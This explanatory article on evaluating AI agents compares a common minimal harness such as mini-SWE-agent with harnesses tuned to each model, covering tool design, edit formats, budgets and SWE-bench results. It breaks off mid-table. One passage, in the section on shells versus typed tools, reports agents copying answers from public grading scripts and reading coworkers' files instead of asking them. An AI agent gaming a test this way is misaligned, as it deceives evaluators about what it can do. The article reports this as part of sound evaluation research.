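# Whether to test every AI model in the same minimal harness or tune the harness to each model

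## What is a benchmark harness, and what does an agent's score measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to give it the task, run the commands it writes and return the results. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, includes the prompt, the tools, the handling of a long history, the retries and the stopping rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading, and an agent's score on it is the result of running a particular model in a particular harness.

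Evaluators comparing models can therefore run every model in the same harness, often a very simple one, or tune the harness to each model so that each does as well as it can. The two procedures can produce different scores and sometimes different winners.

A benchmark task leaves much for the harness to determine. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems: an instruction, an environment with the necessary files and programs, a known-correct solution, tests that grade the result, and limits on processor, memory and time. None of these parts determines how the instruction reaches the model or what happens when the model replies.

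### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit traces a run that starts with a small request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. Before the model does anything, the harness builds a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, the working directory and finally the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The harness designer chooses nearly everything except the request, and designers choose very differently. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses for tool use. One had a standing prompt of about 200 words that fixed only the output format. The other's was about 2,000 words and included worked examples and a planning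 procedure.

The model then outputs a request to run the project's tests, and the harness has to recognise it as a request. Some models send tool calls in a structured format, but others write them as ordinary text that the harness must parse. If the text contains a stray comma, a strict parser reports a failed call, while a permissive one repairs the text and continues. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same output can therefore make a run fail in one harness but not in another.

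Next the harness executes the command. The harness's designer has decided where the command runs, how long it may take and whether its effects carry over to later commands. The minimal harness mini-SWE-agent starts every command as an independent process, according to its project page, *Nano SWE Agent*. If a model changes directory in one command, the next command still starts in the original directory. The change would persist in a harness that keeps one shell session open.

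In Anthropic's example, the output shows three failing tests. The harness adds this to the history and queries the model again. The model reads two files, edits auth.ts, reruns the tests, which now pass, and writes a closing message. In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model chooses an action and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The harness designer also chooses what to return. Codex returns the model's earlier private reasoning, in encrypted form, along with the output of the commands; another harness might return only the output.

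A benchmark task can take hundreds of such steps, and every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the history approaches that limit, the harness can drop the oldest messages or replace the history with a condensed version, which is called compaction. Codex and Anthropic's toolkit both compact automatically past a set threshold. According to the toolkit's documentation, specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The more elaborate harness documented in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow in a separate phase of its loop.

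In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) shows how much the harness can affect an agent's score. Lewis ran one model, with the same weights throughout, in two configurations of the same harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. The control supplied the full conversation in order. The alternative shortened older tool results as the context window filled and intervened when the work became repetitive or stalled. The model fully solved 43 tasks with the control and 72 with the alternative. The window was very small, at 20,480 tokens, and two mechanisms changed together, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of shortening alone or about models with larger windows.

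Finally, the harness stops the run, usually when the model replies without requesting a tool, though it can check the work first. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, which accepts the model's claim to have finished, with Mingbird, a harness for small models that runs executable checks before stopping. A harness can also set hard limits. A cap of two rounds of tool use would have ended Anthropic's example before the model edited anything. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page sets a limit of two million uncached tokens, input and output combined, after which the model must submit its work as it stands.

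A time limit can make a faster harness look more capable. At the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench in Codex than in Terminus-2, a harness that evaluators use across many models. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared, which shows that Codex's advantage had mainly been speed. Evaluators should therefore report the time limit as well as the harness with each score.

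### The score belongs to a pair

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the loop down formally. A harness $H$ consists of three procedures. $C_H$ builds the context $c_t$ that the model sees at step $t$ from the current state $s_t$, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model $M$ draws an action $a_t$ from its response distribution $\pi_M$. Then $U_H$ executes the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$. One turn of the loop, in outline, is:

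$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\;C_H\;}\; c_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_M\;}\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\;U_H\;}\; o_t,\, s_{t+1}$$

This repeats until the remaining procedure, $T_H$, ends the run. The harness calls the model at only one point in the loop, where the model receives $c_t$, never the full state.

The benchmark's tests give each finished run a mark between 0 and 1. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses $B(M,H)$ for the average mark of model $M$ in harness $H$ over all tasks and repeated runs, with the tasks and budget held fixed. There is no corresponding $B(M)$, because a model without a harness has no score on an agent benchmark.

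People who talk about "a model's score" may have either of two quantities in mind. One is the common-harness score. The evaluator picks a harness $H^*$ and reports $B(M,H^*)$ for every model. (The asterisk marks the harness as the common one; it does not mean the best one.) SWE-bench does this in its "Bash Only" ranking, where every language model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The other quantity is the model's best score over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all permitted harnesses:

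$$B_{\max}(M) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} B(M,H)$$

The maximum over permitted harnesses is meaningful only if the rules fix the budget and exclude harnesses with the solutions written into their prompts, which would bring almost any model close to 100%.

The work of getting a model to perform as well as it can is elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the distance between the two quantities:

$$G(M,H^*) = B_{\max}(M) - B(M,H^*)$$

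METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses the term in its guide to evaluating autonomy. The gap depends on the harness as much as on the model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran a range of models in seven harnesses. GLM-5.3 scored highest in OpenCode, with 70.3 points, compared with 68.7 in Claude Code and 61.8 in Nanobot. Its gap from the OpenCode score is therefore 1.6 points if Claude Code is the common harness and 8.5 if Nanobot is.

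### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark permits two harnesses. Harness 1, the common one, drops the oldest messages when the context window fills. Harness 2 compacts the history and reruns the project's tests before it lets the model finish. The numbers below are invented.

| | Harness 1 (common) | Harness 2 | Best score | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% | 64% | 4 points |
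| Model B | 55% | 70% | 70% | 15 points |

Model A scores 5 points higher than Model B in the common harness, but Model B's best score is 6 points higher than Model A's. This could happen if B writes long outputs and keeps losing the original instructions under Harness 1. Harness 2 would then fix a problem that A barely had, so B would gain more from the switch. That unequal benefit is a model–harness interaction, the part of a score that comes from how well the model and harness fit together. A variance decomposition can estimate the size of this interaction across a grid of models and harnesses.

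The scores of 60 and 55 measure the models under fixed conditions. Since only the model changed, the 5-point difference comes from swapping A for B, and an evaluator who keeps Harness 1 unchanged can add next year's models to the same list. The evaluator can't conclude from these scores that B is unable to solve more than 55% of the tasks, or that a company that can use either harness should buy A.

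The 64% and 70% figures are the relevant ones for that company, because it will run a model and a harness together. They are also relevant to anyone who needs to know how much a model could do when skilled people set it up, including people who run some safety evaluations. But each figure measures the model and harness together, so part of B's 70% is due to the work of whoever wrote Harness 2.

Comparing A's 64 with B's 55 answers neither question. This comparison arises easily when one team publishes a model's score in its own best harness and another team publishes a rival's score in a plain one. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, makes the related complaint that when teams each use their own best scaffold, the comparison mixes the quality of the scaffolds with that of the models.

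### Why nobody knows the best score

In the invented benchmark the maximum is exact because the rules allow only two harnesses. Real rules allow an unlimited number, and an evaluator tries only a few. The highest score among them is a lower bound on $B_{\max}(M)$, since a harness that nobody has written yet may do better. Subtracting the common-harness score then gives a lower bound on the elicitation gap. Zhang and colleagues cite the case of GPT-5.4, whose score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated procedure rewrote its harness. The model's maximum was therefore at least 7.3 points above its first score, and there is no reason to think that 77.0% is the maximum either.

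METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, and treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others. If one model's best known score is 70% and another's is 64%, the second may still have the higher maximum, because less effort may have gone into tuning its harness.

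Chance adds an error in the opposite direction, because scores vary from run to run and the highest of several tends to be too high. In *MedicalHarness*, the model Gemma4-26B averaged 0.57 on 23 retrieval tasks in the Hermes harness, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across three repetitions. Reporting only the highest run would overstate the model's score even in that one harness. The lower-bound argument holds for true averages, so evaluators need to score the winning combination on fresh runs before they report it.

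The same caution applies to a real grid with the same shape as the invented one. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the minimal harness, GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 55.0% to 52.5%. In the fullest harness, where both models did best, GLM-5.1 led by 65.5% to 63.5%. Each model was run only twice in each harness, and the leads amount to two or three tasks, so the reversal might well disappear in a repeat. GLM-5.1's 13-point gain between the two harnesses is much harder to attribute to chance.

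### Minimal and identical are different properties

Discussions of fair testing often conflate minimal harnesses with identical ones. A minimal harness is an agent loop with a short prompt, a few general-purpose tools, and no added components for planning, review or search. An identical harness is the same for every model in a comparison. SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking aims for a harness that is both, but a harness can be either one without the other.

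A harness can be elaborate and still be the same for every model. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to hold the harness fixed, and they recommend smolagents, the one with the 2,000-word prompt and the planning procedure, as a reference implementation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) includes a harness built from the openJiuwen framework, with seven coding tools, context compression and a reminder of the remaining time. This harness is the same for every model and has no model-specific prompts. Even with its extra features, it was not the best harness for every model. Claude Opus 5 solved 41% of Terminal-Bench 4 in it and 57% in another harness, OpenHands.

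A minimal harness can also vary from model to model. SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software tasks, runs all models in one minimal loop with identical prompts, but it uses the generation settings that each model's developer recommends, and a shorter context for models that cannot handle 128,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues count sampling settings as part of the harness. By that definition, SWE-rebench adjusts its harness slightly for each model, though it applies the same rule to all of them.

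Two models tested under the same harness name may also have worked from different prompts. Codex, for example, comes with separate base instructions for particular models and loads the matching set unless the user supplies a replacement, as Bolin describes.

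## What goes into a minimal harness, and what makes a tool self-descriptive?

mini-SWE-agent is close to the smallest harness that can run a benchmark. Its main agent class takes about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux. The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench had earlier built SWE-agent, a harness that relied on special tools and interfaces. According to SWE-agent's *Mini SWE Agent* page, they wrote the small version because newer models no longer needed most of that.

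### The loop

A blog post, *MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold* (2026), reproduces the source code of version 2. Condensed, the loop is:

```
history = [standing prompt, task with instructions]

repeat:
    stop if the run has exceeded its step limit or cost limit
    reply = query(model, history, tools = [bash])
    if reply has no valid bash call:
        add to history: an error message on how to call bash
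        go to the next turn
    add reply to history
    for each command in reply:
        run it in a new process, with a time limit
        if it succeeded and its first line of output is the submission phrase:
            end the run and keep the rest of the output as the answer
    add the outputs to history, cutting the middle of very long ones
```

The harness keeps a linear history, adding each turn to the end and never summarising or reordering earlier ones. The saved log of a run therefore matches what the model received, which makes failures easy to trace. But a long run becomes expensive and can fill the context window.

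Since each command runs in its own process, the evaluator can send it to a sealed container without keeping a session alive. The prompt warns the model that changes to the working directory and environment variables don't carry over to the next command. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by the harness's developers (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues), reports that this restriction matters little in practice and suggests that working with full file paths may even help models, but it gives no measurements for either claim.

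To finish, the model prints a fixed phrase followed by its patch (the list of changes it made to the code). The prompt includes instructions to use separate commands for writing the patch to a file, inspecting the file and submitting it.

The standing prompt is a single sentence, but the message with the task is much longer and recommends a workflow: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the problem, edit the code, run the script again and test edge cases. So even this harness includes some advice on method, which probably helps a model that would not otherwise work that way.

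### How the harness reads a command

In version 1, the model wrote its command in ordinary text and the harness extracted it by pattern matching, as *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes. This works with any model that can produce text. Version 2 uses the tool-calling interface, so each command arrives in a structured format. The page for version 2.3.0, which SWE-agent released in May 2026, still advertises that the harness doesn't need tool calling, but the benchmark's own runs now use tool calling.

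Lieret and colleagues expected the choice between the two methods not to affect performance. According to SWE-bench, however, scores from 1.x and 2.x releases may not be comparable. The temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, changed at the same time. Runs with 1.x set it to zero where the model allowed it, while runs with 2.x leave it unset. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one needs the harness's version number, even though its name and its one tool have stayed the same.

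### What a model needs to know about a tool

In version 2, the tool's name is "bash", its description is "Execute a bash command", and its only parameter is a required string containing the command. This short definition is enough because developers train their models to use bash.

A tool that an evaluator has just invented has no such history. The model receives its name, description and parameter list, and never sees the code behind it. A self-descriptive tool has to make up for that in its own definition, without extra instructions for particular models. The definition should give:

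- a name that matches what the tool does, and its purpose, including when to use something else
- the type of each parameter, whether it is required, and its default value if not
- limits, such as a maximum file size
- what a successful call returns
- for each likely mistake, an error message that explains how to correct the call

Here is an invented file-editing tool, first in a terse version:

```
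edit(file, a, b)
    Edits a file.
    On failure: "Error: invalid edit"
```

And here is the same tool in a self-descriptive version:

```
replace_text
    Replaces a passage in an existing text file.
    To create a new file, use bash.

    path         string, required. Full path of the file.
    old_text     string, required. The passage to replace, copied exactly,
                 including spaces and line breaks. It must occur only once
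                 in the file unless replace_all is true.
    new_text     string, required. The replacement. An empty string
                 deletes the passage.
    replace_all  true or false, default false. Replaces every occurrence.

    Limit: files up to 1 MB.
    Returns: the changed lines, numbered, with three lines on either side.
    On failure: leaves the file unchanged and returns the reason and a fix.
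```

Suppose a model tries to change `return false;` to `return true;` on line 31 of a file that contains `return false;` three times. It sends the old and new text as `search` and `replace`, parameter names it learned from another tool.

The terse tool returns "Error: invalid edit". The model may work out that it should have used `a` and `b`, but its second call fails too, because the passage is ambiguous, and the error message is the same. The model can't tell that it fixed one mistake and has another left. It might now try line numbers or edit the file through bash instead, and every attempt uses up a turn.

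The self-descriptive tool responds to the first call with "Unknown parameters: search, replace. Use old_text for the passage to replace and new_text for the replacement. File unchanged." The second call uses the correct names and returns "old_text occurs 3 times, on lines 14, 31 and 52. Include a neighbouring line so that it matches once, or set replace_all to true. File unchanged." The third call includes line 30 and succeeds.

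Both versions would make the same change to the file. But a model whose training happened to include a tool with the parameters `file`, `a` and `b` would use the terse version correctly on the first try, so that version partly tests familiarity with the tool.

mini-SWE-agent puts most of its explanation into its error messages. If a reply contains no usable command, the harness returns the specific fault, such as a missing argument, along with the tool's name and a sample call. When a command produces too much output, a warning suggests viewing fewer lines or narrowing the search.

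### Experiments on tool descriptions

Many published tools fall well short of this standard. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside software. It found repeated tool names in 73% of the servers, wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093.

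They then tested how much the descriptions matter. For ten types of server, they kept the code fixed, varied one quality of the description at a time and recorded how often a model selected the tool over 1,000 requests. A clear account of the tool's function raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5. Completeness added 8.3 points when the request was detailed and 3.6 when it was vague.

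In a second test, Wang, Li and colleagues took groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one description in each group. Models chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. That baseline assumes random choice, and the servers' actual shares before the rewrite might have been different. Both tests also measured which tool a model picks, but in a small harness with one editing tool, whether the model calls it correctly matters more.

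Wrong parameter descriptions cause that problem. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) reports that some tools in the benchmark StableToolBench had parameter lists that did not match the real software, so calls failed even when the model had chosen the right tool and used it sensibly. The researchers corrected the lists for every method they compared. Otherwise, the evaluator's errors would have counted as model failures.

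However, clear descriptions may not remove the advantage of familiarity. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) compared fitting tools' names to a small model with rewriting their descriptions for clarity. Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly among similar tools 65.7% of the time with fitted names and 45.3% with clearer descriptions. Combining the two methods gave the best results on a reliability test for three of four models, so they seem to solve different problems. A shared harness can use the clearer descriptions, but it can't fit its names to each model.

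A model can also call tools it knows from training when the harness doesn't offer them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did this even when the prompt defined no tools. After rebuilding those tools and the model's own message format, Mavrin measured 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 60.7% OpenAI published.

### A familiar shell or a few documented tools

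An evaluator who wants a neutral harness can rely on a shell that all the models already know, or offer a few well-documented tools. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared a shell with typed tools, which have fixed names and defined parameters, on office work. They used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The first benchmark had 60 typed tools and the second had 20. The model, task text, base prompt and stopping rules stayed the same while the tools changed.

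| Average score | Typed tools only | Bash only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Bash alone beat the typed tools in all four rows, and adding the typed tools to bash made no detectable difference. On TheAgentCompany the gap was more than 20 points, but some of it may come from functions the typed tools lacked. That benchmark comes with no typed tools for models, so the researchers wrote the 60 themselves, and these covered less than a model could reach through the shell. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own typed tools, the gap was 5 to 7 points.

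As for neutrality, moving from typed tools to bash helped the two models by similar amounts: 24.5 and 7.4 points for Opus 4.8, and 21.8 and 4.8 for GPT-5.5. A shell also lets each model work in its own style. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 used heredocs, which pass multiple lines of text to a program, in 82.7% of its bash calls, while Opus 4.8 used them in 16.8%. But both models come from developers whose own coding agents are built around a shell, so the experiment can't show whether bash would be equally fair to a model with little shell training.

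The shell's main drawback is weaker security. While developing their tests, Mak and colleagues caught agents with shell access copying answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. The researchers had to block network access to the scripts and encrypt the files. A fixed list of tools would have given the agents fewer ways to do this.

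The definitions and outputs of documented tools take up space in the context window. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) identifies this use of space as the main obstacle to offering a model very many tools. In Mak and colleagues' runs on TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used 264,000 tokens per task with bash alone and 569,000 with bash and typed tools, for about the same score. Harness designers disagree about how many tools are worth having. The eleven coding agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined range from a single bash tool to more than 109 tools.

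The same tool definition may not work with every provider. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface rejects a flexible parameter type that Google's accepts, while Google's rejects a keyword that is common in tool definitions elsewhere. The evaluator must then either restrict every tool to what all the providers accept or maintain several versions. This problem hardly arises with bash, since its only parameter is a string.

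Some evaluators combine the two approaches. Epoch AI's SWE-bench harness provides bash, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool, because many other developers have adopted these formats and they have changed little over several generations of models. Design Arena's *Agentic Harness*, which people use to vote on working apps and games built by models, offers between 13 and 23 tools depending on the project type. All models get the same set, except that a few families get file tools from their own provider.

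### Edit formats

Editing gets this special treatment because developers train their models on different formats. Willison (2026) observes that Claude's editing tool uses search and replace, while Codex uses a patch format that OpenAI has trained its models on. Willison asks whether independent harnesses should now include several editing tools and pick the best one for each model.

Researchers have mostly compared three general formats for editing files. In search and replace, the model copies the old passage and writes the new one. In a unified diff, it marks removed and added lines with minus and plus signs, under a header with line numbers. In whole-file editing, it writes out the complete file again.

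The edit format can greatly affect how well a single model edits code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) gave Llama-405B a file and an instruction derived from a human programmer's fix. The model solved 53% of the problems with search and replace and 30% with unified diffs. In *AiXapply* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 made 91.6% of edits correctly when it rewrote the whole file, 74.9% with search and replace, and 56.0% with unified diffs. But rewriting took about 3,700 tokens and 109 seconds per edit, compared with 460 tokens and 14 seconds for a diff.

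*Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found no such gap with two other DeepSeek models. Whole-file editing and search and replace performed about equally well and used similar numbers of tokens. File length may explain the difference in token use between the two results, because rewriting takes more tokens as the file gets longer, while the tokens needed for search and replace depend on the size of the edit.

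Some failures come from the format itself, regardless of the model's ability. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to convert 97 known-correct edits into each format. Eleven of the search-and-replace versions failed, all because the passage appeared more than once in the document, as in the invented example above. Unified diffs avoided this problem by using line numbers, and all of them worked. Search and replace can also fail when the code contains the symbols that separate the old text from the new, according to *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026).

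Model size matters as well. In *Diff-XYZ* (2025), one model scored zero on every measure with search and replace, while another scored between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models were better at picking out a passage that occurs only once.

An evaluator's choice of a single editing tool could therefore change some models' scores by 20 points or more in tests like these. The effect on an agent's final score is probably smaller, because these experiments mostly graded individual edits and an agent can try again after a clear error message. With only bash, the model can choose whether to rewrite the file, substitute text or run a short script.

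### Settings that every harness has to choose

The designer of even a minimal harness has to choose some numbers and rules. The table gives published examples, including defaults from OpenJarvis, a separate project with its own version of the mini-SWE-agent loop.

| Setting | Published choices |
|---|---|
| Time limit for one command | 30 seconds in the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues; 120 seconds in OpenJarvis |
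| Output limit | mini-SWE-agent shows the first and last 5,000 characters once an output reaches 10,000 |
| Turn limit | 30 turns in OpenJarvis |
| Token budget | 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads at Epoch AI; 4,096 tokens per turn in OpenJarvis |
| Reasoning effort | the provider's default in the tests by Mak and colleagues |
| History | mini-SWE-agent keeps everything in order |
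| Information about the budget | a reminder after every turn at Epoch AI; none in mini-SWE-agent's messages |

The turn limit and the token budget are closely connected, because the harness sends the whole history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds $k$ tokens, a run of $n$ turns processes about

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per turn, 50 turns come to about 2.6 million tokens and 100 turns to about 10 million. Most of these are repeats of earlier text, which providers can store and reread cheaply, and this is why Epoch AI sets a separate and much higher limit for cached reads.

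A low turn limit affects some models more than others. In a 2025 SWE-bench experiment, mini-SWE-agent switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its results improved little beyond about 50 steps. When run on its own, Sonnet 4 kept improving slowly for longer. A 30-turn limit would probably have lowered its score more than GPT-5's, since GPT-5 tended to submit earlier. The limit also greatly affects the reported cost, because most of the money goes to tasks the agent never solves.

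Reasoning effort, the amount of private reasoning a model does before it answers, has no obvious neutral value. SWE-bench (2025) ran the GPT-5 models at medium, their default. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard at Princeton, defines low, medium and high effort as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI, so "medium" can mean different amounts of computation for two models in the same ranking. Using each provider's default has the same weakness, and using the maximum raises the cost. Mak and colleagues warn against comparing their APEX-Agents scores with those on the public leaderboard, partly because they used default effort and the leaderboard uses the maximum.

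Reminders about the remaining token budget can also change a model's behaviour. If a reminder shows that few tokens are left, the model can stop exploring and submit a partial fix. Otherwise, it may start a long test run just before the harness stops it.

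## Why give every model the same simple harness?

Evaluators who run every model in one small harness want to attribute differences in score to the models, and to keep their own ideas about how to solve the tasks out of the test. They also want results that outsiders can check and scores that can be compared across years. The developers of SWE-bench adopted such a harness after two years of letting people submit any system they liked.

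### How SWE-bench got its bash-only ranking

When the benchmark came out in 2023, the best score was a couple of percent. In the launch post for the new ranking, SWE-bench (2025) recalled that models of that period, when used as agents, would rerun a failed command unchanged, assume that a command with no output had never run, and get the whitespace wrong in their edits. Developers wrote increasingly complicated harnesses to work around these faults. The 2024 paper *SWE-agent*, from the same team, reported that a custom interface for navigating and editing code greatly improved an agent's work, and that its agent scored 12.5%.

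Custom systems then filled the rankings. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries for SWE-bench Verified by September 2025, 74 of them from companies. The entries were built on 59 distinct approaches, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found a wide range of architectures among them. SWE-bench's developers consider all of these valid ways to fix software issues, but they had originally wanted to compare language models, and the mixture of harnesses made that very hard.

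In July 2025 the SWE-bench team added the Bash Only ranking, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 65%, while o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 60%. According to the launch post, most of the more elaborate agents scored about 70%. That five-point gap probably understated what harness engineering could add, since Martinez and Franch found that an entry with a custom harness had reached 76.8% by September and that the top results used Claude Sonnet 4.

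Bash Only is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified on SWE-bench's home page, but the benchmark's tasks no longer separate the best models. Vals AI, a company that runs mini-SWE-agent independently, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on its SWE-bench page as of September 2026 and has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. OpenAI had stopped using it in February, citing flawed tests and leaks into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). mini-SWE-agent is still used elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, the newer benchmark DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit such leaks, runs all its current configurations in that harness.

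### Attributing a difference to the models

If two teams submit two models in two harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the difference in score comes from the models. Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem. It helps to split a score into parts:

$$B(M,H) = \mu + a_M + b_H + c_{MH}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and harnesses, $a_M$ is how far model $M$ is above or below that average, $b_H$ is the same for harness $H$, and $c_{MH}$ is the model–harness interaction. When models 1 and 2 both run in $H$, the difference between their scores is

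$$(a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1H} - c_{2H})$$

When two models run in the same harness, its general quality, $b_H$, cancels out of the difference between their scores. If model 2 runs in another harness $K$ instead, the difference also contains $b_H - b_K$, which comes from one team's better engineering.

The choice of harness can have a large effect on a model's score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks in the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% in Agentless. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. Differences of 8 or 10 points would decide most comparisons between models with similar scores.

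The interaction between harness and model doesn't cancel, however, so the argument only works if the harness suits all the models about equally well. Brand and Denain gave every model the same tools in their own runs, and some models often failed to call them and so failed the task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with this setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. These two scores alone don't show whether Agentless is a better harness in general or the other tools suited this model badly.

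The argument applies equally to an elaborate common harness, such as the smolagents-based harness that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses for several benchmarks.

### Fixing the environment as well

Zhu and colleagues argue that a common harness isn't enough, because the agent's environment can also change the score. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses live search. When other researchers saved fixed copies of the web content, they found that many answers had changed or become inaccessible. A model tested later could therefore score lower than an equally good model tested earlier.

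The service that runs the model also affects the result. Microsoft Azure's content policy may block a prompt that OpenAI's own interface accepts, and the benchmark then records a failure. Different inference engines (the programs that run a model's weights) can also produce slightly different outputs from the same open model. This rarely matters for a single answer, but in an agent run one different command can change everything that follows.

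Even the list of tasks can vary. On its SWE-bench page, Epoch AI says that it excludes 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. If Epoch counted its 16 excluded tasks as failures instead, a score of 75% on the other 484 would drop to 72.6%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the harness and use environments that reset to an identical state, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks, tools and subject matter. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's speed, density and temperature constant to compare two wing shapes. They also say that people who use graphics chip benchmarks don't compare scores from different reference platforms.

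The wind tunnel analogy is imperfect because air flows by the same physics around every wing, whereas a harness is a set of design decisions, and some models have been trained in similar harnesses. Zhu and colleagues would also let researchers use custom harnesses that share an inference interface, a way of dispatching tools and a memory format, and they expect the scores to remain directly comparable. But two such harnesses could still have very different prompts and planning procedures, which their paper lists among the causes of incomparable scores. Evaluators who accept the main argument should therefore use a single version of one harness.

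### Leaving out ideas about how to solve the task

One reason to keep the shared harness minimal is that every added component reflects someone's idea of how to do the work. People add a planning step because they think planning first helps. SWE-agent's file viewer showed only 100 lines at a time because its designers thought models would work better that way. If one model needs such help and another doesn't, the component narrows the gap between their scores and hides the first model's need for it. The launch post for Bash Only promised a comparison without a scaffold "to prop up bad LMs".

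SWE-bench's developers apply the same restraint to later changes. They make general fixes and clarify the prompt, but they do not tune the configuration to raise scores. Such tuning would also risk overfitting the configuration to these tasks.

Whether the extra components still help is an empirical question, and the answer has changed as models have improved. Brand and Denain wrote in mid-2025 that SWE-agent's special tools gave better results than ordinary shell commands. Vals AI's more recent results favour the minimal harness:

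| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The Claude Code and Codex runs cost between a third and a half as much as the mini-SWE-agent runs and took about a quarter of the time. Those agents may have stopped earlier or reasoned less, so their results don't prove that fuller harnesses hold these models back. Factory's agent is a better comparison, since it used nearly as much time and money as mini-SWE-agent and still scored 6.4 points lower. On short bug fixes like these, a strong model seems to lose little without a fuller harness.

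A minimal harness has fewer built-in assumptions than an elaborate one, but it still has some, because leaving a component out is also a design decision. For example, a harness that never compacts its history favours models that finish before the context window fills.

### Letting outsiders check the result

A short public harness lets anyone see exactly what a model received and rerun the test. SWE-bench estimated in August 2025 that anyone could reproduce its GPT-5-mini result for $18. OpenAI did not disclose the tools or harness behind its gpt-oss-20b scores, so Mavrin had to rebuild both.

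mini-SWE-agent is longer than its short agent class suggests. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. That is still manageable for an outsider, though few people will read all of it.

A better test is whether two organisations get the same scores. SWE-bench ran its Bash Only ranking again in February 2026, and Vals AI has tested the same ten leading models in the same harness:

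| Model | SWE-bench's run | Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
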